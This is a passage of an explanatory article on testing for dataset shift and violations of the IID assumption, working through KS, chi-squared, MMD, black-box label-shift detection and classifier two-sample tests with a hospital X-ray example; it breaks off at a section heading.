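# Detecting Dataset Shift and Violations of the IID Assumption in Machine Learning

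## What do "IID", "exchangeable" and "dataset shift" mean?

Machine learning fits a model to past examples and then applies it to new ones. A hospital might train a classifier to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays that radiologists have already read, measure its accuracy on a few hundred more from the same archive, and then use it on next month's patients. The measured accuracy is a guide to next month's performance only if the new X-rays resemble those in the archive. The standard way to make "resemble" precise is to assume that the data are independent and identically distributed (IID). Vovk notes in *Testing randomness* (2020) that theorists prove the performance guarantees of mainstream prediction algorithms under this assumption. He concludes that once a predictor is in use, it makes sense to monitor whether the new data remain IID and to retrain when they stop.

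Data are often not IID from the start. *Physical imaging parameter variation drives domain shift* (Kilim, Olar and colleagues, 2022) points to differences in human tissue, physicians' labelling and scanner settings, which together make the IID assumption false for medical images. Several families of statistical tests are designed to detect such violations, but they do not all test the same thing, so the definitions matter.

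### The two halves of IID

A sequence of observations is IID when every observation comes from the same distribution and none influences another. Either condition can fail while the other holds.

Suppose the detector in an X-ray machine ages, so that average image brightness rises by a hundredth of a standard deviation with each patient. The patients are unrelated, and knowing that one image is unusually bright for its place in the sequence doesn't help predict the brightness of the next. The draws are therefore independent, but they are not identically distributed. The 500th image comes from a distribution centred about five standard deviations above that of the first, so a brightness threshold tuned on the first fifty images will be useless by then.

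Data can also fail to be IID in the opposite way, by being identically distributed but not independent. Suppose a sticky coin's first toss is fair, and every later toss repeats the previous result with probability 0.9. By symmetry, each toss taken alone lands heads half the time, so the distribution never changes. But each toss depends on the one before, so the results come in long runs. Statisticians call a series like this autocorrelated, and a patient's temperature, read every minute, behaves in much the same way. The dependence makes each toss less informative, so 900 sticky tosses estimate the overall frequency of heads about as precisely as 100 independent ones.

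### Exchangeability

There is a weaker property that turns out to be easier to test. Observations are exchangeable when every reordering of them is equally probable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, write this as

(Z₁, …, Zₙ) has the same distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)) for every permutation σ.

Three X-rays, one positive (1) and two negative (0), can appear in the order 100, 010 or 001. If the observations are IID and each is positive with probability p, every order has probability p(1 − p)², so the sequence is exchangeable. With the sticky coin, 100 and 001 each have probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045, but 010 needs two switches and has probability 0.005. The probability depends on the order, so the sequence is not exchangeable. The ageing detector's sequence is not exchangeable either, because bright images are more probable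 late in the sequence than early.

IID data are always exchangeable, but the converse does not hold. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of a pair of binary observations in which 00 and 11 each have probability 1/8, and 01 and 10 each have probability 3/8. Swapping the two positions leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the pair is exchangeable. But the observations are dependent, because the second has probability 1/2 of being 1 overall and only 1/4 when the first is 1. Patients drawn at random without replacement from a finite pool are also exchangeable but dependent, since every order is equally likely but each draw changes who remains.

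### Dataset shift and its three kinds

X is the input (the image) and Y is the label (pneumonia or not). *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) defines dataset shift as a difference between the joint distribution P(X, Y) that generated the training data and the one that generated the data of interest. The joint distribution can be factored as P(X) × P(Y|X) or as P(Y) × P(X|Y), and the common names for kinds of shift depend on which factor changes and which stays the same.

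Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner that produces sharper images, so P(X) changes. If a given image still implies the same probability of pneumonia, P(Y|X) has stayed the same, and this is covariate shift. But a grey haze that meant fluid on the old machine could be an artefact of the new one, in which case P(Y|X) has changed too. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) uses a separate term, acquisition shift, for changes in how a scanner turns anatomy into an image, to distinguish them from changes in the patients. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024), however, classifies new scanners as covariate shift.

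Next, winter comes and more of the patients have pneumonia. P(Y) changes, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before, so P(X|Y) stays fixed. This is label shift, and it makes the classifier's probabilities wrong. Suppose 80% of patients with pneumonia show a certain opacity, and 10% of the others do. When 10% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the opacity has it with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. When 30% have it, that probability rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or 77%. A model trained in summer will therefore underestimate the probability of pneumonia in January. According to the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, label shift is the natural assumption where Y causes X, as diseases cause symptoms; covariate shift suits cases where X causes Y.

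Class proportions can differ greatly between datasets. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 cases in the test set from Duke were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a dataset from iCAD. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older, so this was not label shift alone.

Finally, the hospital adopts a new diagnostic rule. The same image now gets a different label, so P(Y|X) changes, and this is called concept shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a possible real example: a radiologist would have labelled patchy opacities as bacterial pneumonia before 2020, but might label them as COVID-19 afterwards. In the purest case, P(X) does not change at all. In the textbook chapter's example, every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat" overnight, but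 the photographs stay the same, so nobody could detect the change from the photographs alone. Detecting such a shift requires new labels, which may be slow to arrive. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points out that they may not be available at all for a model that predicts events far in the future. Castro and colleagues see no clear way to correct for the shift without assumptions about how the labelling changed, and somebody may have to relabel the data.

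Terminology varies between papers. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, prevalence shift or target shift, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses "feature drift" for any change in P(X) and "concept drift" for a change in P(Y|X). It is also not always possible to tell which kind of shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), which deals with estimating class proportions in new data, notes that under its assumptions one cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift using the data alone.

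Real changes also tend to combine several kinds of shift. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts of a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after, the share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, while the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Besides this change in the mix of patients, the new disease may well have changed the link between vital signs and sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so the extra alerts could have been correct.

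### What rests on the assumption

The most familiar practice that depends on IID data is the random split. A developer shuffles the data, trains on four fifths of it and tests on the rest. Shuffling makes the two parts exchangeable with each other, however the data were collected, but it doesn't make next month's patients exchangeable with either part. The textbook chapter describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men, which used patients as its sick subjects and university students as its healthy ones. A classifier could have separated the groups almost perfectly, and a random split would have confirmed that result, because the healthy subjects in the test set would also have been students. Partitioning can also create a shift within the data. *Study on the Impact of Partition-Induced Dataset Shift on k-fold Cross-Validation* (Moreno-Torres, Sáez and Herrera, 2012)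 found that partitioning data for cross-validation (repeated splitting, with each part serving once as the test set) can introduce covariate shift between the parts, and that the amount depends on the partitioning scheme.

Error bars on a test score depend on the independence assumption. If a classifier gets 90% of 1,000 test images right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±1.9 points. This formula assumes that the 1,000 images are independent draws. In the mammography data that Roschewitz and colleagues used, however, every exam has four images. If the classifier were always right or wrong on all four together, the 1,000 images would be equivalent to only 250 independent draws, and the correct interval would be ±3.7 points. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore sampled whole exams. They also kept exams intact when they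 shuffled data for their tests, because breaking them up inflates the rate of false alarms.

Conformal prediction, a technique for attaching guaranteed margins of error to any model's predictions, needs only exchangeability. For example, a hospital with a model that predicts how many days a patient will stay can compute the model's absolute errors on 99 patients outside the training data, then use the 90th smallest error as the margin on either side of each new prediction. If a new patient is exchangeable with the 99, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it falls within the margin with probability at least 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for every model and every data distribution, though a bad model gets wide intervals. If the new patients are harder to predict, their errors fall in the top ranks more often, and the 90% guarantee no longer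 holds.

### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

A statistical test measures the evidence against a statement called the null hypothesis. In shift detection, the null hypothesis is some version of "nothing has changed". Maia Polo and colleagues write one for each kind of change, so one states that P(X) is the same in both datasets, another that P(Y) is, another that P(Y|X) is, and so on.

Suppose the hospital's classifier has flagged 10% of X-rays in years of records, and it flags 17 in a new batch of 100. If the rate is still 10% and the patients are independent (the null hypothesis), the probability of 17 or more flags is 2.1%. This is the p-value, the probability under the null hypothesis of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is not the probability that nothing has changed, which would also depend on how often changes occur in this hospital.

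To turn p-values into decisions, the hospital picks a level, say 5%, and raises an alarm whenever the p-value is at or below it. Here that means an alarm at 16 flags or more. If nothing has changed, this still happens by chance 4% of the time, and each such alarm is false. As Vovk states the definition, a p-value is valid if, under the null hypothesis, the probability that it is at or below any level ε is at most ε, so the false alarm rate can't exceed the level the hospital picks.

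A test also has a power, which is the probability that it detects a real change. If the flag rate has risen to 15%, a batch of 100 patients reaches the alarm threshold of 16 flags only 43% of the time. With 400 patients, the threshold rises to 51 flags and the power to about 91%. The absence of an alarm in a small batch is therefore weak evidence that the flag rate hasn't changed.

Researchers find the same pattern with more elaborate detectors. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares two monitoring toolkits, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, and reports that detection rates generally improved as the window of images grew, although one Alibi-Detect method did well even at the smallest size. Detection also depends on the type of shift, because a test with power against some changes can have almost none against others. With 250 new mammography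 exams, Roschewitz and colleagues detected only 25% of scanner shifts by comparing the classifier's outputs, but at least 80% by comparing image features, unless those features came from an untrained network. For changes in disease prevalence, comparing outputs worked better.

### Two choices

Anyone setting up such a test must first decide what to compare. One option is to test whether a reference sample, taken to represent normal conditions, and a sample of new data come from the same distribution. This suits the new scanner, because its installation date separates the two samples. Maia Polo and colleagues work in this setting and assume that the observations within each dataset are IID, so the distribution can change only at the boundary between the datasets. The ageing detector has no such boundary, and the sticky coin has no earlier normal period to use as a reference. For these, it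 is more natural to take a single sequence in its order of arrival and test whether it is exchangeable, meaning that the order doesn't matter.

The remaining choice is when to test. A batch test runs once on a fixed set of data, while an online test updates after every observation. Repeating a batch test is a poor substitute for an online test because the false alarms add up. If the hospital reruns its 100-patient test every week on fresh patients, each run has a 4% chance of a false alarm, and over a year in which nothing changes the chance of at least one is 88%. Online methods therefore need a different way of counting evidence, and the known ones for exchangeability track the capital of a gambler who bets against it. A batch test can establish that a finished dataset was never IID, though Vovk remarks of one such result that it is not particularly useful. The hospital can use an online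 test to decide when to retrain.

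## How can two samples be compared to see whether the data have changed?

A two-sample test compares a reference sample, such as X-rays from the hospital's old scanner, with a sample of new data. A test that uses only the images needs no new labels, but it can detect only changes in P(X). The classical tests compare one number at a time, but an X-ray consists of many thousands of numbers.

### One feature at a time

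Take average brightness. For any value z, the hospital can work out what fraction of the reference images are no brighter than z, and do the same for the new images. As z increases, each fraction climbs from 0 to 1 and traces a curve, the empirical cumulative distribution function. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

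If 60% of the old images are no brighter than some value, but only 35% of the new ones are, D is at least 0.25. When nothing has changed, the probability that D exceeds a given value doesn't depend on the shape of the brightness distribution, as long as it is continuous, so the same thresholds work for every continuous feature. For a test at the 5% level with n images in each sample, the threshold is about 1.36 × √(2/n). This is 0.19 for n = 100 and 0.019 for n = 10,000.

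If brightness follows a bell curve and its mean moves by a fraction δ of a standard deviation, the largest gap between the true curves is about 0.4δ. The threshold for 100 images therefore corresponds to a shift of about half a standard deviation, and the threshold for 10,000 images to a twentieth. With a million images in each sample, a two-hundredth would be enough. A shift that small would hardly affect any diagnosis, but two real samples almost never come from exactly the same distribution, so the test will flag nearly any pair of samples if they are large enough. Reading D alongside the p-value helps because D estimates the size of the change.

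For categories, the usual choice is Pearson's chi-squared test. Suppose each sample contains 200 patients. In the reference sample, 100 came from the emergency department, 60 from the wards and 40 from outpatient clinics, and in the new sample the counts are 80, 60 and 60. If the proportions haven't changed, the best estimate of them comes from pooling the samples, which gives expected counts of 90, 60 and 50 in each. The test statistic adds up the squared differences between observed counts O and expected counts E, each divided by the expected count:

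X² = Σ (O − E)² / E = 2 × (100/90 + 0 + 100/50) = 6.2

With three categories, the 5% threshold is 5.99, so the test raises an alarm, with a p-value of 4.5%. Here too the result depends on sample size, and with ten times as many patients in the same proportions, X² would be 62.

### Many features

Suppose the hospital tests 50 features, each at the 5% level. If the features are independent and nothing has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so a feature is flagged only if its p-value is at most 0.1%. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the overall false alarm rate is at most 50 × 0.1% = 5%, however the features are related. The correction also reduces the power to detect real changes. With 100 images in each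 sample, the KS threshold for each feature rises from 0.19 to 0.28.

The correction is stricter than necessary when features are correlated. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, give the example of a two-class model whose predicted probabilities are tested class by class. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the second test repeats the first, and halving the level only lowers the power. They suggest calibrating the level on the reference data instead. The hospital would split its old images at random 100 times, run the whole procedure on each split, and use the 5th percentile of the resulting p-values as its level. About 5% of comparisons between two random parts of the same archive will then produce a false alarm.

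Testing features one at a time misses changes that are only in how the features relate to one another, whatever correction is applied. Suppose half of the reference patients have haze in both lungs and half have it in neither, while every new patient has haze in exactly one lung, the left as often as the right. Each lung is hazy in 50% of images in both samples, so testing the left lung and then the right would show no change, even though no patient in one sample has the same pattern as a patient in the other.

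### Maximum mean discrepancy

Detecting that kind of change requires a test that compares whole images. The most popular one uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) developed in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. The MMD is the largest difference between the two distributions' average scores that any function can produce by assigning a score to every image, with a limit on how sharply the scores can vary.

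Searching through functions sounds laborious, but there is a shortcut. A kernel k(x, y) is a measure of how similar two images are, and it also determines which functions f are allowed. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²), which equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ sets how quickly it falls. With such a kernel,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

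where x and x′ are independent draws from the reference distribution, and y and y′ from the new one. In words, it is the average similarity within each distribution, added together, minus twice the average similarity between them. If the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is 0.

With m reference images and n new ones, the standard unbiased estimate, which *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives in the same form, replaces each expectation by an average over pairs:

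[1/(m(m − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ_{i,j} k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

For example, suppose two old images have brightness 0 and 1, two new images have brightness 2 and 3, and γ = 1. The similarity between the two old images is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368, as is the similarity between the two new images. The four similarities between old and new images average 0.101. The estimate is 0.368 + 0.368 − 2 × 0.101 ≈ 0.53.

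The choice of kernel determines which differences the test can detect. Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two can't distinguish two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one has heavier tails. They call the Gaussian kernel characteristic, meaning that MMD is 0 only when the distributions are identical. In their example, they compare a bell curve with a Laplace distribution (which has a sharper peak and heavier tails) of equal mean and variance. The best f, known as the witness function, is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace distribution is denser, and positive in between. Plotting the witness function therefore shows where two distributions differ.

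The bandwidth γ still matters with a characteristic kernel. If γ is tiny, every pair of distinct images has a similarity near 0, and if γ is huge, every pair has a similarity near 1. In either case, the three averages barely differ. A common rule of thumb, the median heuristic, sets γ to the median distance between pairs of images.

### The permutation p-value

The hospital can't interpret an MMD² of 0.53 until it knows what values to expect when nothing has changed. Unlike the KS statistic, MMD has no universal table of exact thresholds, because its behaviour depends on the distribution of the data. Gretton and colleagues derive thresholds that are valid for every distribution, but describe them as conservative. The common alternative is a permutation test, which pools the images, shuffles the "old" and "new" labels, and recomputes MMD² for each shuffle. If the scanner made no difference,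 the real labelling is equivalent to one more shuffle, so its MMD² is equally likely to have any rank among the shuffled values.

There are six ways to choose which two of the four images count as old. The real split, {0, 1} against {2, 3}, gives 0.53. The split {0, 3} against {1, 2} gives −0.02, and {0, 2} against {1, 3} gives −0.52. (An unbiased estimate of a quantity close to 0 will sometimes be negative.) Each split counts twice, since either side can be the old one, so two of the six labellings reach 0.53 and the p-value is 1/3. This is the smallest p-value possible with four images, so even the most extreme result is weak evidence.

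Larger samples have too many labellings to list, so software draws B of them at random. Maia Polo and colleagues use the formula

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

and show that the resulting false alarm rate is at most the chosen level. With 999 shuffles, 12 of them at least as large as the real value, p is 13/1,000. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 99 shuffles could never satisfy a Bonferroni level of 0.1%. The argument also requires the pooled images to be exchangeable, which is why Roschewitz and colleagues moved whole mammography exams when they shuffled.

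The estimate uses the similarity of every pair of images, so its computing time grows with the square of the sample size. Two samples of 1,000 images contain about 2 million pairs, and two samples of 100,000 contain about 20 billion. Gretton and colleagues also offer a version whose computing time grows only in proportion to the sample size. It needs more data to reach a given power, but less computing time overall.

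### Loss of power in high dimension

Large images pose another problem besides computing time. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) studied how the power of MMD changes as the number of dimensions d grows. This depends on what else changes with d, so they held the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant, which is a standard measure of how easily two distributions can be told apart. In one of their examples, both distributions are spherical bell curves with standard deviation 1, and their centres differ by 1 in the first coordinate only. The remaining coordinates contain only noise.

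They find that MMD² is approximately 1/(e(d + 2)) when the bandwidth is √d, which is about what the median heuristic gives. Increasing the dimension from 100 to 10,000, the number of pixels in a 100 × 100 image, therefore cuts MMD² about a hundredfold. No other bandwidth does better in this example, and one that is too small makes MMD² shrink exponentially with dimension. In simulations, the test's power fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried.

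This contradicted a common belief that kernel tests cope well with high dimension. Reddi and colleagues trace the belief to two sources. One is a theorem of Gretton and colleagues that bounds the error in estimating MMD by the same amount in every dimension, which is little help if MMD itself shrinks towards 0. The other is the choice of experiments. Gretton and colleagues had reported good power in high dimension for two bell curves whose centres differed in every coordinate, so each added dimension also added evidence. In the hospital example, if the new scanner brightens every pixel, a larger image makes the change easier to detect, but if it alters one small region, the other pixels mostly add noise.

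### Reducing the dimension first

One remedy is to compress each image into a few numbers and compare those. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested several ways to do this on small images of 784 or 3,072 numbers each. Principal components analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the images vary most and keeps only each image's position along them. Random projections use randomly chosen directions instead and require less computation. An autoencoder is a neural network that passes an image through a narrow layer and is trained to reconstruct it, and the values in that layer serve as the summary. Each method reduced an image to 32 numbers. Rabanser and colleagues then either ran a KS test on each number with a Bonferroni correction, at a level of 0.05/32 or about 0.16%, or applied MMD to all 32 together.

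They fitted each reduction on training images and ran the tests on separate reference images, because otherwise the reduction itself could cause a false alarm. A neural network's predictions are often more confident on images it was trained on, so its outputs on those may differ from its outputs on new images even if the scanner is the same.

Any reduction maps many different images to the same summary, so some shifts will leave the summaries unchanged. Suppose one corner of every old X-ray is black. Those pixels never vary in the reference data, so PCA gives them no weight. If the new scanner prints a small white mark in that corner, the 32 numbers won't change, even though a KS test on a single corner pixel would detect the mark. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are trivial to construct, but speculate that they are very rare in practice unless somebody is trying to evade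 detection.

### Black-box shift detection

The hospital's pneumonia classifier already reduces each X-ray to one number. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) proposed comparing a classifier's outputs on old and new inputs in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. They call this black-box shift detection because it doesn't matter how the classifier works internally.

They designed the method for label shift. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of patients who have pneumonia (its true-positive rate) and 20% of those who don't (its false-positive rate), and that half of the patients in the reference sample have pneumonia. The share it flags is then

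0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55

In winter the share with pneumonia rises to 70%. Under label shift P(X|Y) stays fixed, so the two rates don't change, and the share of positive predictions becomes

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69

A chi-squared test can compare the share of positive images in two samples. If 55 of 100 old images and 69 of 100 new ones are positive, X² is 4.2, just above the threshold of 3.84 for two categories. If the true shares are 55% and 69%, random variation will put X² above the threshold in only about half of such samples, so the test will miss the change about half the time.

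The calculation also runs backwards. If q is the new share of patients with pneumonia, the share of positive predictions is 0.2 + 0.7q. Setting this equal to 0.69 gives q = 0.7, so the hospital can estimate how common pneumonia has become without labelling a single new image. For any number of classes, with ŷ for the prediction, p for the old distribution and q for the new one, Lipton and colleagues write

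q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) q(y)

The hospital can estimate each p(ŷ|y) from labelled reference data, and these rates form the confusion matrix. Solving the equations for q(y) requires this matrix to be invertible. With two classes, this means the true-positive and false-positive rates must differ. A classifier that flags 50% of patients whether or not they have pneumonia will flag 50% at any prevalence, so label shift can't be detected from its outputs. With a weak classifier whose true-positive rate is 0.6 and false-positive rate is 0.5, the same rise in pneumonia would move the share of positive predictions only from 0.55 to 0.57. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt show, in theory and in experiments, that the test becomes less sensitive as the classifier's predictive power drops.

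The classifier doesn't have to be accurate. If its two outputs were swapped by mistake, it would be wrong most of the time but would detect a change in the data just as well.

With more classes, the matrix can fail to be invertible in more ways. Suppose a model distinguishes bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia and healthy lungs, but produces the same mix of predictions for bacterial and viral cases. Viral cases could then replace all the bacterial ones without changing the overall mix of predictions. The matrix is also not invertible if the model never predicts some rare class. Lipton and colleagues suggest handling that problem by using the predicted probabilities instead of the final decisions, or by merging classes.

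Lipton and colleagues prove that the distribution of outputs changes if and only if the class proportions do, provided that label shift holds, the matrix is invertible, and every class in the new data also appeared in the old. They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by removing some of the fives from one sample. When they removed none, the p-values were uniform, as they should be. When they removed half, a KS test on the classifier's outputs had more power than a kernel test on the raw images and came close to a test that used the true labels. They attribute the advantage to working in one dimension and cite Reddi and colleagues as showing that high-dimensional testing is "exponentially harder", but Reddi and colleagues report a polynomial loss of power.

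In practice the hospital won't know whether the shift is pure label shift. A fixed classifier gives the same output for the same image, so a real change in the distribution of its outputs always means that P(X) has changed, but the cause may not be label shift. If the new scanner raises the false-positive rate from 0.2 to 0.48 and the share with pneumonia stays at 50%, the share of positive predictions again becomes 0.69, and the calculation above would wrongly give a prevalence of 70%. To check, Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the reference images to match the estimated class proportions and then using a kernel to compare them with the new ones. If the shift is pure label shift, the two sets should agree up to sampling error.

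Changes can also cancel out. Suppose pneumonia rises to 70% in the same month that the new scanner lowers the true-positive rate to 0.7. The share of positive predictions is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.55, the same as before. The classifier now misses 30% of pneumonia cases instead of 10%, but a test on its yes-or-no predictions has no power to detect the change, no matter how many patients the hospital includes.

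### The limit of assumption-free testing

An MMD test with a characteristic kernel can in principle detect any fixed difference between two distributions, since its power approaches 1 as the samples grow. But Gretton and colleagues point out that no test can guarantee high power against every difference at a given sample size.

Suppose the reference distribution is uniform over M = 1,000,000 possible items, and the new one is uniform over a random half of them, with the tester not knowing which half. This is a large change, since half the items no longer occur. If m items are drawn from one of the two distributions, any two of them match with probability 1/M under the reference distribution and 2/M under the new one. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016) shows that the expected number of matching pairs is the number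 of pairs, m(m − 1)/2, times this probability.

| Items drawn | Expected matches, all M items | Expected matches, unknown half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 12.5 | 25 |

A sample of 100 will almost certainly consist of 100 different items. Because the half was picked at random, every set of 100 different items is equally likely in both cases, so no test can tell which distribution such a sample came from. Only repeats carry information, and they start to appear when the sample size m approaches √M, here 1,000. This is the birthday paradox, which also explains why a group of only 23 people has an even chance of including two who share a birthday. With 5,000 draws, counting repeats will usually give the right answer. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that counting repeats tests uniformity with the fewest samples possible, up to a constant factor.

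That calculation assumes the tester knows the reference distribution exactly. A hospital has only a sample from it, which makes the problem harder. Batu, Fortnow and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, gave a test for two unknown distributions that needs a number of samples roughly proportional to M^(2/3). Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, showed that M^(2/3) is the best possible rate for large M and a fixed size of difference. For a million items, M^(2/3) is 10,000, before constant factors.

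There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, and the square root of that number is 10¹¹⁸, so no hospital could collect enough images to rule out every change. Tests on images work because real shifts are usually far more orderly than the loss of a random half of all images. A new scanner tends to change all its images in a similar way, and a few hundred patients can be enough to detect that change in the average brightness, a kernel's similarities or a classifier's outputs.

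## How does a classifier detect a shift?

The tests described so far compare summaries chosen in advance, such as a feature, a kernel or the output of the pneumonia classifier. The hospital can instead train a second classifier, called a domain classifier, to tell old X-rays from new ones. If it does better than chance on images it wasn't trained on, that is evidence that the two samples come from different distributions. This method is called the classifier two-sample test, and *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes it as widely used for high-dimensional data.

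### The test step by step

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) sets out the procedure in five steps. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 images from the old scanner and 1,000 from the new one. It labels every old image 0 and every new image 1, whatever the diagnosis. It shuffles the 2,000 images and sets half of them aside. It trains a classifier on the other half to predict the label, measures the classifier's accuracy on the held-out half, and compares that accuracy with the 50% expected by chance. The held-out half is necessary because a flexible classifier can memorise its training images and score well above 50% on them even when nothing has changed.

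If the two scanners produce the same distribution of images, each held-out prediction is right with probability 1/2, and the number of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution. Suppose the classifier gets 530 of the 1,000 held-out images right. The standard error of the accuracy is √(1/(4 × 1,000)), or 1.58 percentage points, so 53% is 1.9 standard errors above chance and the one-sided p-value is about 0.03. If it instead gets 53 of 100 right, the same accuracy is only 0.6 standard errors above chance, and the p-value is about 0.27 (0.31 by the exact binomial formula).

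A permutation test can replace the binomial one. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, describe two versions. The quick version keeps the trained classifier and shuffles only the labels of the held-out images. The slow version shuffles the labels of all 2,000 images and retrains the classifier after each shuffle. They prefer the slow version because it tests whether any classifier can learn to separate the samples, while the quick one tests only whether this particular classifier beats chance. In the paper's final version, Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) prove that both tests keep the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level. They also prove that each test's power approaches 1 as the samples grow, if the classifier's accuracy stays above 50% by some fixed margin.

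Exams must stay whole here too, or the classifier could get a held-out image right by matching it to the same patient's training images.

### Training data against test data

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also work out the power. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, then with n held-out images the power is approximately

Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard bell curve and z is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. With a true accuracy of 53%, the power is 60% for 1,000 held-out images and 15% for 100. Reaching 80% takes about 1,700 images. If the accuracy is 56%, about 430 are enough, because doubling ε cuts the number required to roughly a quarter.

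The hospital therefore wants an accurate classifier and a large test set, but every image it trains on is one fewer to test on. Here is how three splits of 2,000 images would compare if accuracy rose with training data as shown (the accuracies are invented):

| Training images | Held-out images | True accuracy | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,800 | 52% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 55% | 94% |
| 1,800 | 200 | 57% | 63% |

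The most accurate classifier doesn't give the most powerful test, because training it leaves too few images to confirm that it beats chance. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that the best split between training and test images also depends on the type of classifier. A flexible classifier can find complicated patterns that a simple one misses, but it needs more training data.

Cross-fitting reduces the trade-off. The hospital divides the images into, say, five parts and trains five classifiers, each on a different set of four parts, so that every image gets a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. The five classifiers share much of their training data, so their results aren't independent. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) shows that this type of test still works if the training procedure is stable, which roughly means that changing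 one training example barely changes the classifier.

### How much power accuracy loses

Ramdas and colleagues examined whether detecting a shift with a classifier wastes data, since predicting which scanner produced each image seems harder than deciding whether the scanners differ at all. They studied two d-dimensional normal distributions with the same known covariance and possibly different means. They used Fisher's linear discriminant, a classifier that puts a flat boundary midway between the two sample means and tilts it to allow for the covariance. The natural alternative is Hotelling's test, which measures the distance between the sample means directly and has the best power that any test can guarantee in this setting.

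For n images in total, half from each scanner, with a small true distance D between the means (measured in standard deviations), the power of either test at the 5% level is approximately

Φ(−1.645 + c × nD² / √(32d))

Kim and colleagues find that c is 1 for Hotelling's test and at most 1/√π, or 0.564, for the discriminant's accuracy. Both tests depend on n, D and d in the same way, which makes the classifier test optimal in rate. If d quadruples and D stays the same, for example, each test needs twice as many images. But the classifier test always needs at least √π ≈ 1.77 times as many images as Hotelling's. This is a substantial handicap when data are scarce. Where Hotelling's test has a power of 80%, the classifier test has about 40%.

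The factor of 1.77 has two sources. Dividing the data into training and test halves multiplies the number of images required by √2, or 1.41. Recording only whether each prediction was right, not how strongly the image scored, multiplies it by another 1.25.

*Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) puts the total factor much higher, at 6.3, but bases this on the formulas in the 2016 version of the paper. It also identifies another problem, that accuracy can take only a few values in small samples. With 20 held-out images, 14 correct predictions give a p-value of 5.8% and 15 give 2.1%. A test at the 5% level therefore needs at least 15 correct predictions to reject the null hypothesis, so its actual false alarm rate is 2.1% and it has less power than it would at 5%.

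Kim and colleagues recommend a purpose-built test when data are scarce or have little structure, provided the hospital can specify the kind of change it is looking for. They recommend a classifier when data are plentiful and highly structured, such as images, and nobody can specify the change in advance.

### Using the predicted probabilities

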